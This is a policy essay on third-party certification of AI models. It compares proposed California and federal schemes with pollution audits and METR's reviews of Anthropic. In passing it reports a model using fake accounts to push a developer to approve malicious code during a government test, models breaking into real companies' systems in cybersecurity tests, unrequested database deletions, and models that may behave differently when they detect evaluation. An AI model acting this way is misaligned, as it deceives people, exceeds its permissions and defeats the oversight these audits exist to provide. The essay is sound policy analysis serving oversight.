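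Boeing's employees had no rivals for the job of certifying its aircraft, so competition between certifiers can't explain this failure. The case is a warning for any AI scheme in which a public agency relies on the developer's own tests and staff, even one without private certifiers.

### How far the comparisons go

The incentives carry over to AI fairly well. Under most of the proposals, developers would choose their certifiers and could replace them. There are only a few large developers, and delaying a release can be very expensive, so each would have the means and the motive to press for leniency.

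AI developers get more public attention than a textile plant in Surat. Researchers and customers test new models as soon as they come out, so a certifier that approved an obviously dangerous one would be embarrassed within days. This scrutiny should help with problems that outsiders can find, but it won't help much with models that a company uses only internally or with evidence that stays confidential.

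The most important difference is in measurement, because regulators can catch a lenient checker only if they have something to compare its work with. In Gujarat, a second team could go to the same chimney, usually about ten days after the first, and measure the same pollutants with the same technology. A rating agency's forecasts can eventually be compared with a record of who defaulted.

Some AI failures can be measured and re-checked. If a coding agent makes no unrequested deletions in 300,000 independent trial tasks, a certifier can be 95% confident that the true rate on such tasks is below one in 100,000. Another laboratory could then repeat the tasks on an identical copy of the model. That is a better re-check than Gujarat's engineers had, because a factory's emissions can change between visits. It would still be uncertain whether the trial tasks resemble what customers like PocketOS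 ask the agent to do.

For risks such as a model escaping its developer's control, a certifier has to judge indirect evidence, because nobody can run 300,000 trials and count the failures. That judgment is much harder to check.

### What AI tests can't yet show

An AI model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Pollution audits had a similar weakness because auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could switch on its filters for the day. A regulator can send an engineer to a factory unannounced, but it is harder to hide a test from a model because the model reads everything in the test.

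During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the Institute disagreed in October 2026 about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. A certificate based on those results could mean that the newer models are safer or only that they are better at recognising tests. Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 *Risk Report* that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

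Capabilities are hard to measure too. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If a standard required extra safeguards above 24 hours, a certifier couldn't tell from this estimate whether the model needed them, so one that wanted to please its client could defend saying it didn't.

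Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, thinks the science does not yet support the way people talk about "verifying" and "auditing". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether powerful models might try to undermine human control. Companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether models behave as intended, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Companies also rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to disprove.

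The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) is more optimistic about outside assessment but describes similar obstacles. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outsiders can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in different expertise. But sound assessment also needs tests that measure what they are supposed to, some idea of how people will use or misuse the system, and agreement about which risks matter, and CDT finds all three lacking. Independence doesn't supply any of them, so even under the Gujarat reforms, an honest AI auditor would be poorly equipped to assess a system.

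One response is to start requiring evidence now, while the science develops. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report on implementing California's SB 53, takes roughly this view. It warns that acting too early can entrench bad policies and that waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks, and it sees SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. It also concludes that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment, and enough information about serious incidents.

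That is a good argument for requiring assessments, but a weaker one for giving them much legal weight. A mistaken assessment that only informs a regulator can be corrected the following year. If the same assessment gives the developer a defence, someone injured in the meantime may lose a valid claim.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are among the best examples of how outsiders assess frontier developers today. They have been useful, and they show how difficult it would be to turn such a review into a certificate.

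Anthropic's August 2026 report argued that misalignment, in which models act on aims their developer didn't intend, posed a low risk of catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. The reviewers made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments but didn't alter their conclusions.

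Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

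In a lawsuit, Anthropic could quote the reviewers' agreement that the risk was low, the plaintiff could quote nearly everything else in their review, and a jury could weigh both. A pass-or-fail certificate would omit the reviewers' reservations, and a legal presumption based on it would turn a hedged judgement into an advantage for one side.

Even with more access, two competent organisations could look at much the same evidence and disagree about whether a model had passed a written limit. For a review published in November, Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and extensive other confidential data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

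Readers can't easily judge who was right. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out the same day. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which is better than disclosing nothing. But a judge deciding how much weight to give such an assessment would want to see the missing evidence, perhaps under a confidentiality order.

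Outside review can still catch mistakes. METR's May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. It also found that the survey was too small and too vaguely worded to show much about risk. METR said it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

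Preparing for a review can uncover problems too. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found a fourth incident in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the original search had missed a set of transcripts. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

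The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. METR had already reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on that model, and METR (2026) based its confidence partly on several weeks of public use without a major incident. Neither Anthropic nor METR knew about the January break-in. A certifier approving a model before release wouldn't even have that record of public use.

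Together, the reviews support giving legal weight to narrow findings. A certificate might establish that a named version of a coding agent made no unrequested deletions in 300,000 specified tasks, and a court could reasonably presume that this finding is correct unless PocketOS showed that the test was flawed. A certificate that a model poses little risk of catastrophe is an expert opinion, and the court should treat it as one by letting the jury hear the reasons for it and the doubts about it.

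### How long should a certificate last?

A certificate describes a model at one moment and soon goes out of date. METR's November review came out almost four months after the date of the models it covered. METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't very capable, as the October reviewers thought, a finding that it is safe may not apply to its successor.

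A yearly certificate could be out of date for most of its term. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected to a gap of only a month between the models covered by the August report and the report's publication.

Certifying every update separately isn't practical for a product that changes almost weekly, and it could discourage developers from releasing safety fixes. METR's June 2026 progress report suggests that periodically assessing a whole company is more promising than assessing each model at release. Company-wide assessment would also cover models that a company uses internally for months before release. But it won't show whether this week's version deletes databases, so a court would still need to know what the certifier tested and when.

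The first version of SB 813 had sensible rules for keeping certification up to date. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, each certifier's plan had to explain how long a certificate would last and how large a technical change would require a new one. The Attorney General could revoke a certifier's designation if new technology made its methods obsolete. But certifiers chose their own thresholds, and one competing for clients could have set them so high that developers almost never needed a new certificate.

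Under a better rule, a certificate would keep its special legal effect only if the developer hasn't changed the model beyond a publicly approved threshold, a short fixed period hasn't expired, and the developer has told the certifier about any serious danger it has discovered. In the imagined PocketOS suit, the developer would lose the benefit of its January certificate if it withheld the February reports of deletions from the certifier. If it passed them on and the certifier did nothing, PocketOS would at least have good evidence against the certifier.

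### Which safeguards do the bills contain?

The Gujarat experiment gives the strongest support for having someone other than the company choose and pay the auditor, and for re-checking the auditor's work. The support for the other safeguards is weaker because it comes from individual failures and a few recent reviews. The table compares California's enacted SB 813 with the Great American AI Act, the federal discussion draft that relies most on licensed certifiers.

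| Safeguard | Main evidence | SB 813 | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody other than the developer chooses and pays the certifier | Gujarat audits, credit ratings | No, developers hire their own auditors | No, each large developer retains its own certifier |
| Independent re-checks of the certifier's work | Gujarat audits | Left to the state agency | A federal centre reviews the results of audits |
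| Access to models, staff and unredacted records | PIP, 737 MAX, METR's reviews | Left to the agency and the contract | Yes, for unredacted materials, staff and records |
| Publication of findings | METR's reviews | Left to the agency and the contract | The centre publishes combined findings from time to time |
| Frequent reassessment | METR's reviews | No fixed interval | Twice a year |
| Loss of status for bad work | Little effect in Gujarat without re-checks | Yes, on grounds the agency will set | Yes |

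The federal draft is stronger on access and frequency, according to the summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But it apparently still lets a developer switch certifiers, which preserves the relationship that caused trouble in Gujarat. Reviewing a certifier's results is also different from repeating its tests, and Gujarat's regulator received audit reports for years without learning much from them.

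The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals rely on government evaluators, who would not be paid by the companies they evaluate. Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would work inside those companies, so they should have the best view of what developers are doing. But the independence of government evaluators would depend on politics and public budgets, and a public agency can still end up relying on the company it oversees, as happened with the 737 MAX.

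Anthropic's policy framework comes closer to the Gujarat reforms because it suggests paying evaluators from government or pooled funds, so that they don't depend on any one developer. It would also require evaluators to say whether the company's redactions were appropriate, and let them publish their concerns as long as they protected confidential information. Those are better terms than METR had in October, when Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. So far Anthropic has only proposed them, and neither SB 813 nor the Great American AI Act requires them.

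California's first plan for certifiers is an example to avoid. It required them to be independent of the AI industry but set no threshold for independence, and each certifier would have audited its own board and funding and reported the results to the Attorney General. The companion law AB 1405 now sets independence standards for registered auditors, but the Gujarat auditors had similar rules.

The Government Operations Agency still has to decide how California will designate certifiers. Assigning certifiers to developers at random would be difficult in a voluntary scheme, because a developer that disliked its certifier could leave. Re-checks would be easier to introduce. As a condition of designation, the agency could require certifiers to keep their test materials and arrange access to the version they tested. It could then pay another laboratory to repeat a random sample of the tests without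 warning. Re-checks would cost far less than the commission California dropped, and they would give the agency grounds to suspend a lenient certifier before anyone gets hurt.
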